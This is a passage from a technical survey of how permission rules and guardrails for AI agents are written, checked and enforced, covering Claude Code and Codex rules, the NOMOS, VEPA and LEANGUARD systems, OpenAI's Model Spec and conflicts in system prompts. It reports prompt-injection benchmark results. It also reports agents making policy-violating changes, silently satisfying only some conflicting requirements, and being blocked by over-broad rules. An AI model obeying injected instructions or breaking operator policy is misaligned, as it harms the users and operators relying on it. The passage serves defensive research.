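combinations, few enough to test them all. But a test with one rule at a time would have missed the fault in which users' allow rules overrode administrators' ask rules. Finding that takes two conflicting rules from different sources.

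### Warnings in Claude Code

Since version 2.1.3, Claude Code has warned users about unreachable permission rules, both when they save a rule and when they run its diagnostic command. The warning includes the source of each rule and a suggested fix. The source matters because the unreachable rule and the rule that overrides it may be in different files, one of which the user has never opened.

This check should report the previous section's example, in which an ask rule for every command shadowed the allow rule for `git`. No allow or ask rule can shadow a deny rule in Claude Code, so the warnings mostly reveal policies that are stricter than intended, and they help people avoid needless prompts more often than dangerous actions.

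The check is also accurate only if the engine follows its documented order. The check already existed when users' allow rules were overriding administrators' ask rules. If the check assumed the documented order, it would have reported such an allow rule as unreachable while the rule was suppressing prompts.

Later versions of Claude Code look for mistakes within a single rule. At startup, they warn about any deny or ask rule whose tool name matches no known tool. This catches misspellings and names copied from the screen. For example, the tool labelled "Stop Task" is called `TaskStop` in rules, so a deny rule for `Stop Task` would block nothing. The check skips names that contain an underscore, and the names of tools from external servers always contain one, so a misspelt deny rule for such a tool produces no warning. AgentCore's validator would reject the same mistake. Claude Code also checks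 only the tool's name, so it would accept a rule for the shell tool with `git psuh` in place of `git push`.

Another warning, added in version 2.1.246 in August 2026, concerns allow rules with a wildcard in the wrong place. In `git * main`, the asterisk stands for any text, so the rule allows every `git` subcommand, as well as options that can make `git` start other programs. An author who wanted to allow a few harmless commands on the main branch would have allowed far more. The mistake was easy to make, since Anthropic's changelog had used this pattern as an example when version 2.1.0 introduced such wildcards. A search for shadowed rules would not find the problem, because the rule works as written and needn't conflict with any other.

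When Ishikawa tried the new warning, the message included the rule, the danger and a safer form. Claude Code then continued the session and exited with the success code. A person at the screen would see the message, but an overnight job that checks only the exit code would miss it. Since 26 October, Claude Code has shown each user a startup warning about a rule in a settings file only once, unless the rule changes. This reduces clutter, but a user who ignores the first warning won't get a reminder.

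### Examples inside Codex rules

Codex lets authors attach examples to a rule: commands that it must match and commands that it must not. OpenAI's *feat*, the November 2025 code change that introduced them, compares them to unit tests, the small automatic tests that programmers write for individual pieces of code. A rule with examples might look like this:

```
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
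    decision = "forbidden",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git status"],
)
```

Codex checks the examples when it loads the file. If the author had typed `psuh` in the pattern, the first example would fail. OpenAI's *execpolicy*, a later code change, describes how Codex would then refuse to load the policy and point to the file and line. This is stronger than a startup warning because nobody can overlook it and keep using the faulty rule.

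The examples test only whether the pattern matches, so they don't catch a wrong or missing decision. A rule with no decision line defaults to "allow". If the rule above lacked `decision = "forbidden"`, it would permit pushes outside the sandbox and both examples would still pass. The examples also don't reveal conflicts between rules, because Codex checks each example only against its own rule. An allow rule can pass all its examples even if a stricter rule in another file always overrides it.

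A separate command, `codex execpolicy check`, fills part of this gap. OpenAI designed it to take a command and one or more rule files, and to report the strictest decision and every matching rule. It would show both the missing decision line and the stricter rule in the other file if the author tried the right command and included the right files. Mutation testing can measure how well a set of test commands covers a policy by introducing deliberate errors into the policy and checking whether any test fails.

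The table compares these checks, assuming each agent had them. "Full test" means sending a request through the whole running agent, with all its settings files, and comparing the decision with the intended one.

| Fault | Unreachable-rule warning | Name and wildcard warnings | Examples in a rule | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow rule shadowed by a broader ask | yes | no | no | yes |
| OpenCode's catch-all deny | no | no | only if path matching was at fault | yes |
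| Order lost when OpenCode merged files | no | no | no | yes |
| Administrator's ask overridden by a user's allow | no | no | no | yes |
| Antigravity's implied ask | only if it includes implied rules | no | no | yes |
| Hook approval overriding a deny | no | no | no | yes |
| Misspelt tool name in a deny | no | yes, unless exempt | yes | yes |
| Wildcard before the subcommand | no | yes | only with a suitable example | only with a suitable request |

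A full test can find every fault in the table, but only if somebody thinks of a request that triggers it. The warnings don't require this, so they are useful for mistakes that authors don't expect.

### Updates that change what a rule does

An agent's maker can change a policy's effect without anyone editing the policy. In less than four weeks in late 2026, Anthropic made several such changes to Claude Code:

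- **14 October:** an allow rule for one external server's tools stopped covering servers with certain similar names.
- **6 November:** a broader deny began to override a session's exact ask rule.
- **9 November:** tool calls made by mods, the extensions described earlier, stopped producing prompts even where the user had an ask rule. Deny rules and organisation policy still applied.

The October and 6 November changes made Claude Code stricter, while the 9 November change removed some prompts. Millstone and colleagues argue that anyone who makes claims based on policy analysis should pin the version of the analyser. The same reasoning applies to the engine. Before an update, an operator can run a saved list of requests through the old and new versions and compare the decisions. This is a limited form of change-impact analysis in which the policy stays the same and the engine changes.

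## Safety rules written by language models

A person can write a coding agent's permission rules in a few minutes, but an airline's policy on changing bookings may fill many sections of prose. Researchers now use language models to turn such policies into rules for tool calls, as Mondl and colleagues did with Cedar. The policy engine then enforces whatever the model wrote, including rules that a human employee would recognise as absurd. Three systems from October and November 2026 (NOMOS, VEPA and LEANGUARD) try to prevent this by checking the rules or the engine that applies them.

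### Compiling a written policy

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that works in four passes:

1. Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Ordinary software checks the proposed rules, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five runs agree on.
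4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The model can choose conditions only from a list that a person has prepared, such as "the cabin is basic economy", and it specifies only when to block a call. Software then classifies the rule as a prohibition, which blocks a tool while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a tool until its condition holds. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely, and some blocked exactly the case that the policy permitted.

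The person also prepares two tables, one listing the tools that can satisfy or clear each condition and the other listing the arguments that each condition reads. The third pass uses these tables and the tools' descriptions, so it needs no language model or logic solver. It first rejects any rule whose condition isn't on the list, then makes five checks in order. Yu and colleagues counted the faults in two policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers.

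| Fault, in the order of the checks | Response | Airline | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool in this domain can ever satisfy or clear the condition | Reject the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" although its condition concerns only some | Reject the rule | 11 | 2 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for tools that only read | Remove those tools | 5 | 0 |
| A tool has no argument that the condition can read | Remove that tool | 8 | 1 |
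| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy or clear its condition | Remove those tools | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

The compiler rejects any rule that has no tools left. It then checks for pairs of rules that require incompatible states for the same tool, such as one that requires an order to be pending and another that requires it to be delivered. The vote removed three more airline candidates and one retail candidate. After the compiler merged duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

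The percentages count every proposal, including those that repeat the same mistake. The model reads each clause five times, so it can make the same mistake up to five times. For example, five of the airline candidates linked the same insurance clause to the same wrong tool.

### A rule that blocks its own remedy

The retailer's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. The blocked tools include the two that look up a user ID. The agent has no other way to authenticate anyone, so it can never use any tool.

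This is a deadlock. A search for conflicts or shadowed rules wouldn't find it, because no other rule contradicts the faulty one and it takes effect on every request. If $T$ is the set of tools that a rule blocks and $E$ is the set of tools that can satisfy or clear its condition, the repair is

$$T \leftarrow T \setminus E.$$

The repaired rule still blocks refunds and order changes for strangers, but the agent can now look customers up.

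The check considers one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass it and still deadlock. Suppose one rule blocks order lookups until the agent has sent the customer a code, and another blocks sending codes until the agent has looked up an order. Yu and colleagues built a file with two rules of this kind, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem. The Firewall Policy Advisor could similarly miss a rule that several others cover together. A program could find joint deadlocks by listing the tools that no rule blocks, adding every tool whose conditions can be met using tools already on the list, and repeating the second step until nothing changes. The agent can never use a tool that is not on the list at the end.

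### A prohibition that never fires

The opposite fault is harder to notice because the agent keeps working. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the messages and documents an agent reads. One condition, `recipient_unknown`, is true when an agent tries to send something to a recipient that the user hasn't named and that isn't in the records. The condition reads an argument called `recipient`, but the model attached it to an email tool whose argument is called `recipients` and to chat tools with no such argument.

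When the argument is missing, the condition is false, so the prohibition doesn't apply and the call goes ahead. The Cedar rule about files on hold could fail in much the same way. A precondition is safer because a missing fact leaves it unsatisfied and the call stays blocked. Preconditions are therefore the preferred form in NOMOS for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

An added check compares the arguments that each condition reads with those that the tool accepts. If they don't match, the compiler substitutes a broader condition, "the user did not name this target", or drops the tool from the rule if no substitute exists. On the benchmark's Slack tasks, this was the only difference between two sets of rules:

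| Slack tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 70.5% | 90.5% |
| Rules without the argument check | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Rules with the argument check | 0% | 14.3% |

The repair stopped the remaining attacks, but also most of the useful work. People often ask a chat assistant to act on something it has to find by reading, such as a link that a colleague posted, and the broader condition blocks that link as well as one planted by an attacker. Before the repair, the prohibition was silently failing, so the policy seemed to block much less useful work than it does when the prohibition works.

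### How agents performed

Yu and colleagues tested an agent on τ²-bench with the checked rules and with no rules. They counted the calls that changed a record and broke the written policy, using a separate set of handwritten rules to identify violations.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, NOMOS | Retailer, no rules | NOMOS, retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
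| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Under the rules, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed at least as many tasks. A forbidden change usually leaves the booking database in the wrong state, so the task would have failed anyway, and refusing the change gives the agent a chance to try something else. Neither difference in tasks completed is statistically significant for a single attempt, but the airline agent became significantly better at completing the same task two, three or four times in a row.

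These results don't show what the checks contribute, because no agent ran on τ²-bench under unchecked rules. To measure that, Yu and colleagues compiled one fixed batch of proposals with and without the checks. Without them, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work, and the retail rules included the authentication deadlock. With them, every rule could work, but this was nearly certain in advance because "could not work" meant having one of the faults that the checks remove. The result without the checks is more informative, because it means that most of the unchecked rules were useless or harmful.

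A stronger model did not solve the problem. A frontier model proposed 91 airline rules, six of which read arguments that their tools do not have. One rule required authentication for all 14 airline tools, although none of them authenticates anyone. That rule would have refused every call if NOMOS had not repeated some of its checks when loading the file.

### Adding rules without undoing earlier decisions

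NOMOS compiles a finished document, whereas *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich et al., 2026) starts with an empty policy and adds rules as people report whether an agent's actions were safe. A language model first converts each action into a record with fixed fields, such as the kind of data, the recipient and whether anyone authorised the action. Each field takes a value from a fixed list or "unknown". A rule $r$ lists the values it accepts in some of the fields and gives a decision $d_r$, either allow or refuse. Its scope is the set of records it matches.

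Two rules $r$ and $s$ conflict if

$$d_r \neq d_s \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Scope}(r) \cap \text{Scope}(s) \neq \emptyset.$$

One rule might block sending confidential data outside the organisation, while another allows sending anything to a recipient the user has authorised. A witness to this conflict consists of the two rules and a record that matches both, such as a confidential file going to an authorised outside auditor. Witnesses are easy to find because two rules overlap exactly when, for every field, some value satisfies both.

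VEPA rejects any policy that contains a conflict. Firewall administrators routinely write a general rule and a separate exception that conflicts with it, but in VEPA the exception has to go into the conditions of the general rule. Because an accepted policy has no conflicts, it needs no combining rule, the order of its rules makes no difference, and no rule can shadow another.

A policy without conflicts can still be worse than the one it replaces. Suppose the agent leaks a report to an authorised outside recipient, and the model adds a rule refusing all email to outsiders. This conflicts with the rule that allows authorised recipients, so VEPA rejects the change and returns the witness. The model then narrows the older rule to recipients inside the organisation. This removes the conflict, but the agent can no longer email an outside auditor, which the old policy correctly allowed.

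Nguyen and colleagues call this a regression. If $C$ is the set of labelled examples $(e, y)$ that the old policy decided correctly, where $e$ is a record and $y$ the right decision, the regressions of a new policy are

$$\{(e, y) \in C : F_{\text{new}}(e) \neq y\}.$$

In VEPA, adding a rule without changing the others can't cause a regression, because any rule that overturned an existing decision would conflict with the rule that produced that decision. Regressions come from deleting or rewriting rules, often so that new ones can be added.

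VEPA tries up to 30 candidate changes in each round. It rejects those that create a conflict or use a field or value that doesn't exist. It scores the rest separately on repairing past failures and on preserving correct decisions, then chooses the policy whose lower score is highest. A policy that scores 0.8 on both would beat one that scores 0.9 and 0.7. A change can therefore be chosen even if it makes some correct decisions wrong, though this lowers its preservation score.

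A rule that VEPA accepts has no effect until enough labelled examples support it. The default is 13 examples if none contradicts the rule, about 32 if one does and about 51 if two do. These requirements are low. With 13 supporting examples and no contradictions, VEPA's statistical model still gives a probability of $0.95^{14}$, or 49%, that the rule is wrong more than 5% of the time. Reducing that probability to 5% would take 58 examples. The count can also include the examples that prompted the rule, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge makes the evidence look better than it is. An operator can set a stricter standard for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them.

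In the experiments, VEPA judged recorded agent actions from three safety benchmarks, and after each round it received the right answers for half of them. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system wrongly refuses or wrongly permits an action. After ten rounds on a mixture of the benchmarks, VEPA scored 0.86, and the best rival, which stores its lessons as text for a model to interpret, scored 0.80. This comparison covers only actions that matched one of VEPA's active rules. When a language model decided the remaining actions, the combined system still did best.

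After its updates, VEPA got 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for four other learning methods. Removing the check for conflicts and malformed rules lowered its F1 score by 0.13, while removing the requirement for supporting examples lowered it by 0.03. The actions were recorded, as in the study by Mondl and colleagues, so the scores don't measure whether agents could still finish their work.

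### What a proof in Lean covers

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, prove something about the engine that applies the rules. Policies in LEANGUARD contain permits, requirements and forbids, all written in Lean. The engine allows a tool call exactly when

$$\text{some permit holds} \;\land\; \text{all requirements hold} \;\land\; \text{no forbid holds} \;\land\; \text{no error occurs},$$

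counting only the rules that apply to the call. As in Cedar, the order of the rules doesn't matter and a permit can't override a prohibition. But where Cedar skips a forbid that raises an error, LEANGUARD denies the call, so a missing argument can't silence a prohibition.

Rules can also refer to earlier events. A rule might require that the agent has read an order before changing it, or that a customer's approval has remained valid since they gave it. Sankar and colleagues wrote a separate mathematical definition of what such rules mean and proved that the engine matches it for every policy and every history of events. The proof would have failed if the engine had a fault like the one in Claude Code that let users' allow rules override administrators' ask rules.

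Like the proofs about Cedar's engine, the theorem holds even for a bad policy. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The software that reads the company's database reports it accurately.
- Every call that matters goes through LEANGUARD.
- The record of what the customer agreed to is correct. In the experiments a language model produced these records and sometimes got them wrong.

A language model also drafted the rules for τ²-bench from the written policies, and the researchers corrected the draft by hand. The proofs can't reveal any mistakes they missed.

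Five models from the Qwen family attempted 278 τ²-bench tasks each. Without LEANGUARD, they made at least 33 changes that the Lean policy forbids. With it they made none, because LEANGUARD passes on only the calls that its policy allows. Task completion fell from 72.7% without LEANGUARD to 68.9% when the agents learned only that it had denied a call. When they also learned which rule the call had broken and received a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the rate without LEANGUARD.

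On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the agents had no permission to change anything. In the medical tasks, LEANGUARD denied calls to register patients, so most later calls failed because the patient didn't exist. This was the first denial in 992 of the 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents completed without LEANGUARD but failed with it. The effect resembled that of the authentication deadlock, and the theorem about the engine held throughout.

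### Repairing a denied call

Explaining a denial helps an agent correct its call. Agents met the missing requirement and repeated the call successfully for 9.1% of denied actions when the denial named the broken rule and gave a hint, compared with 5.5% when they received a bare refusal.

Lean can also search for a correction without the model. The search tries up to 32 small edits to the call's arguments, in order of preference, and returns the first one that it can prove the policy allows. Sankar and colleagues tested this on 1,613 recorded denials. Such edits can fix only denials caused by argument values, which made up 252 of the total. The search found a correction for 88 of these (35%), typically in two milliseconds. Most of the corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, because the search ran after the experiments.

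The proof shows that the policy allows the corrected call, but the customer may not want it. In 18 cases, the correction charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate, which costs the customer money. The corrected call would still have to pass the ordinary checks, including any requirement that the customer confirm it.

### What each system can catch

| Fault | NOMOS | VEPA | LEANGUARD |
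|---|---|---|---|
| A rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Repairs it, one rule at a time | No check | No check |
| A condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | Removes the tool or replaces the condition | Rejects unknown fields, but accepts "unknown" as a value | Denies the call |
| Two rules give opposite decisions | Finds only incompatible requirements | Rejects the policy | The denial wins |
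| An edit undoes correct decisions | No check | Counts it against the edit | No check |
| The engine departs from its definition | No check | No check | Ruled out by proof |
| A sentence in the written policy has no rule | No check | No written policy to compare | No check |

In VEPA, a condition such as "sensitivity is not confidential" also matches records whose sensitivity is unknown, unless the rule excludes "unknown" as well. This is cautious when the rule refuses an action, but a rule that allows an action will also allow it on data that nobody has classified.

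An operator could combine the three approaches, since NOMOS compares rules with the tools they govern, VEPA compares rules with each other and with past decisions, and LEANGUARD compares the engine with a definition. None of them compares a rule with what the person who wrote the policy intended.

### Whether a rule means what its author meant

NOMOS turned the airline policy's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool `update_reservation_flights` for basic-economy bookings. The rule passes every check. But cabin upgrades on the same flights also require that tool, and the policy allows them even for basic economy. Yu and colleagues measured violations with handwritten rules that contain the same mistake, so they counted these upgrades as violations too. Nobody noticed the error until another language model read a sample of the refusals alongside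 the full policy.

Handwritten rules are nevertheless the main way Yu and colleagues measure the gap between the compiled rules and the policy. To check this measure, they had a language model judge 160 calls too, and it agreed with the handwritten rules on only about half. Of the 77 disagreements, 30 were the model's errors and 43 depended on how the policy is read, for example whether one "yes" from a customer can cover several announced changes. If it can, the undefended airline agent's violation rate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. Three disagreements exposed gaps in the handwritten rules. Filling those gaps raised the retail agent's measured violation rate under NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

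NOMOS can also replay its rules over recorded sessions in which an agent without rules succeeded. In a telecom policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment had become a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue. In the replay, this rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful sessions. NOMOS flags a rule only if the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in such sessions, so the replay missed the basic-economy mistake. Replaying sessions also can't reveal rules that are missing or too weak.

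VEPA uses labels on past actions in place of an author's intention, and Nguyen and colleagues measure how well its rules match that intention by how well they predict labels on new actions. When they reversed a random 10% of the labels that VEPA learned from, its F1 score fell from 0.86 to about 0.81. Consistent mistakes would be harder to detect, because if reviewers always mislabel one kind of action, VEPA can learn a rule that makes the wrong decision but has plenty of support and no conflicts.

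Sankar and colleagues had a language model compare the agents' calls with the original written policy. It found a violation in 9.7% of sessions without LEANGUARD and 6.5% with LEANGUARD and its hints. Across both versions of LEANGUARD, with and without hints, the model flagged 182 calls that LEANGUARD had allowed. For 69 of these, the Lean policy had no relevant rule. Most of the others concerned the customer's consent or facts that the model didn't have, so the 6.5% includes both real gaps in the Lean policy and the model's errors.

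NOMOS and LEANGUARD both base their rules on τ²-bench's retail policy, but the rules differ. LEANGUARD has a rule about where refunds may go, which NOMOS lacks. That gap and one other account for 21 of NOMOS's 40 remaining retail violations. The policy also requires agents to collect all the items a customer wants to exchange before making the call. LEANGUARD has no rule for this. NOMOS has `item_count_mismatch`, but a count can't show whether the customer has finished listing items.

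A program can detect some of these omissions from the policy's wording. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes one that searches a policy for phrases such as "their own records" or "pending" and checks that the generated rule contains a matching condition. This would catch a rule that lets patients read everyone's records instead of only their own, but it works only for the kinds of phrase that somebody thought to include. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver to search for any case in which model-written rules break a safety requirement set in advance, and administrators review the rules before deployment. Like Cedar Analysis, the solver checks only the requirements that somebody has written down. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends adding test scenarios from people who didn't write the rules. Those people would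 need to work from the policy itself, because the handwritten airline rules were also independent of NOMOS but contained the same mistake about basic economy.

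## Conflicts in written instructions and model specifications

NOMOS and similar systems turn prose into rules that software enforces, but most written instructions for agents stay as prose, which the model itself interprets and applies. Operators write some of these instructions in project files or in the system prompt, which the model receives before any request. The model's developer writes others in a specification of how the model should behave.

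### The order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its specification as the Model Spec and trains its models to follow it. The Spec has its own combining rule, the "chain of command". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions in five levels, strongest first:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec, mostly prohibitions, that nobody can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
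3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model, such as an agent's operator.
4. User: instructions from the person using the application.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for instance, overrides the guideline against swearing.

The developer and user levels also include some of the Spec's own defaults, which explicit instructions override. Text that the model only reads, such as a web page or a tool's output, has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

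Between levels, this works like Gemini CLI's tiers, because a higher level always wins. Within a level, a later message supersedes an earlier one, which is last-match. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction, which resembles deny-overrides. The effect of a sentence therefore depends on where it appears. Suppose a user tells an agent to push some code, and the agent has already received the instruction "never push":

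| Source of "never push" | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Not push, because developers outrank users |
| The same user, earlier in the conversation | Push, because the later message wins |
| A web page the agent has read | Push, because the page has no authority |

The order of messages can't settle a conflict between two of the Spec's own sections, because neither is later than the other. OpenAI resolves some of these conflicts one at a time. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of honesty and warmth, where the model should be polite but should not tell white lies. Elsewhere the Spec lists considerations for the model to weigh. An agent should avoid irreversible actions and keep its actions in proportion to the goal, but it should also finish the task quickly and effectively. The list has no weights, so two careful readers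 could disagree about whether to take the same action.

The 2026 revision of the Spec moved the principle about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level. Under the 2025 ranking, operators and users could not override the principle, but now either can do so explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Change-impact analysis could show whether a similar change to a firewall's rules had any effect, but nobody can run that analysis on the Spec.

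### Scenarios that force a choice

Researchers can instead look for conflicts by testing how models respond to invented situations. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph assuring the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, which sets doing the task as requested against giving good business advice.

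For each pair, the models wrote a neutral request and two variants in which the user already favoured one of the values. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers gave the remaining scenarios, more than 410,000, to 12 models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI.

To measure disagreement, a language model first described a range of possible answers to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). It then matched each response to a point on this scale. If $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$, the disagreement among a group of models $M$ on request $x$ is

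$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\left(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\right),$$

where SD is the standard deviation. The researchers treated 1.5 or more as high. Six models scoring 6 and six scoring 3 would just reach that threshold. In a subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things. The five OpenAI models are better evidence about the Model Spec, since OpenAI trained all of them to follow it. Three models judged whether the responses of these five complied with the Spec, and the majority decided. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five. Each column covers 1,000 scenarios:

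| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among the five |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all fail, that is some evidence that no answer could comply, though a sixth answer might have passed.

Zhang and colleagues read examples to see what had gone wrong. Some requests had a plausible research use but also carried a risk. Refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions", while helping seemed to break the safety rules. They call this a contradiction, but they also note that the safety rules didn't list the risks in question, so it was unclear whether those rules applied. Ranking rules by authority can't resolve such a case if the model doesn't know whether the higher-ranked rule applies.

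Other examples exposed gaps in the Spec. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items for self-defence, and the judges passed every response. Some responses also suggested other ways to stay safe, but the Spec gave no reason to prefer these more helpful responses to those that only refused.

A search for disagreement between models can also miss faults that they all share. Every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the Spec told models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. They found it through the compliance check.

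The judges often disagreed too. One flagged 48.1% of responses and the other two about 36% each. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge approved because the Spec allows polite pushback. Another called it a violation because the Spec lets users transform their own material. The results also depended heavily on how the judges' votes were combined. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if a single judge's objection was enough.

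These figures describe an old version of the Spec and invented dilemmas rather than ordinary use. Besides the October 2026 rewrite, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August, so some of the contradictions may be gone. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own test suite, which is meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The suite tests whether models follow the Spec, and a model can fail it even if the Spec is consistent.

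### Contradictions in agents' system prompts

System prompts are shorter than the Model Spec, so a reader can search them more thoroughly. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined the February 2026 system prompts of three coding agents: Claude Code (1,490 lines), Codex (298) and Gemini CLI (245).

For Claude Code, Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by its topic and by whether it required, forbade, advised or informed. Comparing every block with every other under five tests would take about 15,680 checks. Filtering out pairs that had nothing to do with each other left between 100 and 200. Mason found 21 problems:

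- four direct contradictions
- 13 cases of the same instruction repeated in slightly different words
- two unclear priorities
- two unstated dependencies between distant parts of the prompt

The four contradictions all concerned TodoWrite, a tool for keeping a task list. One part of the prompt required the model always to use it, while the instructions for committing code and for proposing changes prohibited it. Mason rates these contradictions as critical because a model making a commit has to disobey one of the instructions. The Firewall Policy Advisor would have given only a warning about a general rule with an exception, which is how most people would probably read the prompt. But a firewall has a fixed combining rule that makes the exception work, whereas the prompt relies on the model to recognise it as an exception. Mason also found that none of the three prompts fully specified which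 source of instructions takes precedence.

Mason estimates that a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems by comparing topics and looking for opposite commands. This is encouraging, but Mason labelled the problems alone, and nobody has checked the labels independently.

Mason also had language models read all three prompts and note anything interesting. Each model received the earlier findings and looked for new ones. The models reported 152 findings for $0.27, including two instructions in Gemini CLI's prompt that an agent can't follow together on any substantial task. One requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call, and the other limits output to fewer than three lines. In an October 2026 correction, Mason acknowledged that nobody had recorded whether each finding was right, so the number of real problems among the 152 is unknown.

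Mason argues that a model given contradictory instructions smooths over the contradiction and therefore can't be relied on to detect it. Other evidence suggests that models often do notice. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark of instructions with conflicting requirements, found that commercial models were good at detecting conflicts but often didn't tell the user about them and instead gave an answer that met only some of the requirements. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents followed an outdated project file over code that contradicted it, even when they recognised the conflict. The study attributes this to the same ordering that ranks one instruction above another. A sentence such as "we use print for progress messages" describes the code and can be out of date, but models are currently trained to treat it as an instruction. Operators therefore can't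 assume that an agent will report a conflict it has noticed.

### When a rule exists only as text

A model can also fail to apply a written rule that contradicts nothing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies this in the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The airline's policy forbids some cancellations, but the cancellation tool carries out any properly formed request. If the agent overlooks the policy, the tool cancels the booking and returns no error. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting a problem.

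The researchers then added four exact checks that read the database before each change:

- whether the booking is eligible for cancellation
- whether the baggage charge is right
- whether the call changes the number of passengers, which the policy never allows
- whether the agent has read the record it wants to change

With these checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same improvement. The estimated share of tasks the agent would complete five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test. Both models are now old, and newer ones may break the policy less often, but an exact check blocks a forbidden change however often the model attempts it.

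In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts, while those without succeeded at most once. Clearer instructions would not have helped, because the agent was wrong about the facts, not the rule. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether repeating the rules more forcefully would work as well as the checks for mistakes that don't involve deception.

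Exact checks can be exactly wrong. The researchers compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution:

| Check | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Record read first | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation check accounted for nearly all the improvement, while the baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. If a check crashes, the call goes ahead, much as Cedar skips a forbid policy that raises an error. In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, similar checks did not improve results.

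### Shadowing without exact match conditions

A program can prove that a firewall rule is shadowed because each rule matches an exact set of packets, but an instruction such as "be careful with customer data" has no exact set of matching requests. Two models may interpret it differently, and so may the same model on two attempts.

The idea applies best where the wording is precise. If an operator requires every reply to be in English, the two sentences alone show that a user's request for French can never take effect. Tool names are similarly precise, which made the TodoWrite contradictions easy to find. Some instructions, however, are too vague to contradict. To build its tests, *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model decide whether each instruction has a meaningful opposite, as "Use markdown formatting" does.

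For vague instructions, the practical alternative is sampling. A tester can delete an instruction, run the agent on many requests with and without it, and see whether anything changes. If nothing does, the instruction may be shadowed, redundant or simply irrelevant to those requests. A conflict found this way comes with a witness, although judges may dispute whether it really shows a conflict. Finding none proves much less. If $n$ independent scenarios reveal no conflict, and $p$ is the share of such scenarios that would reveal one, then with 95% confidence

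$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}.$$

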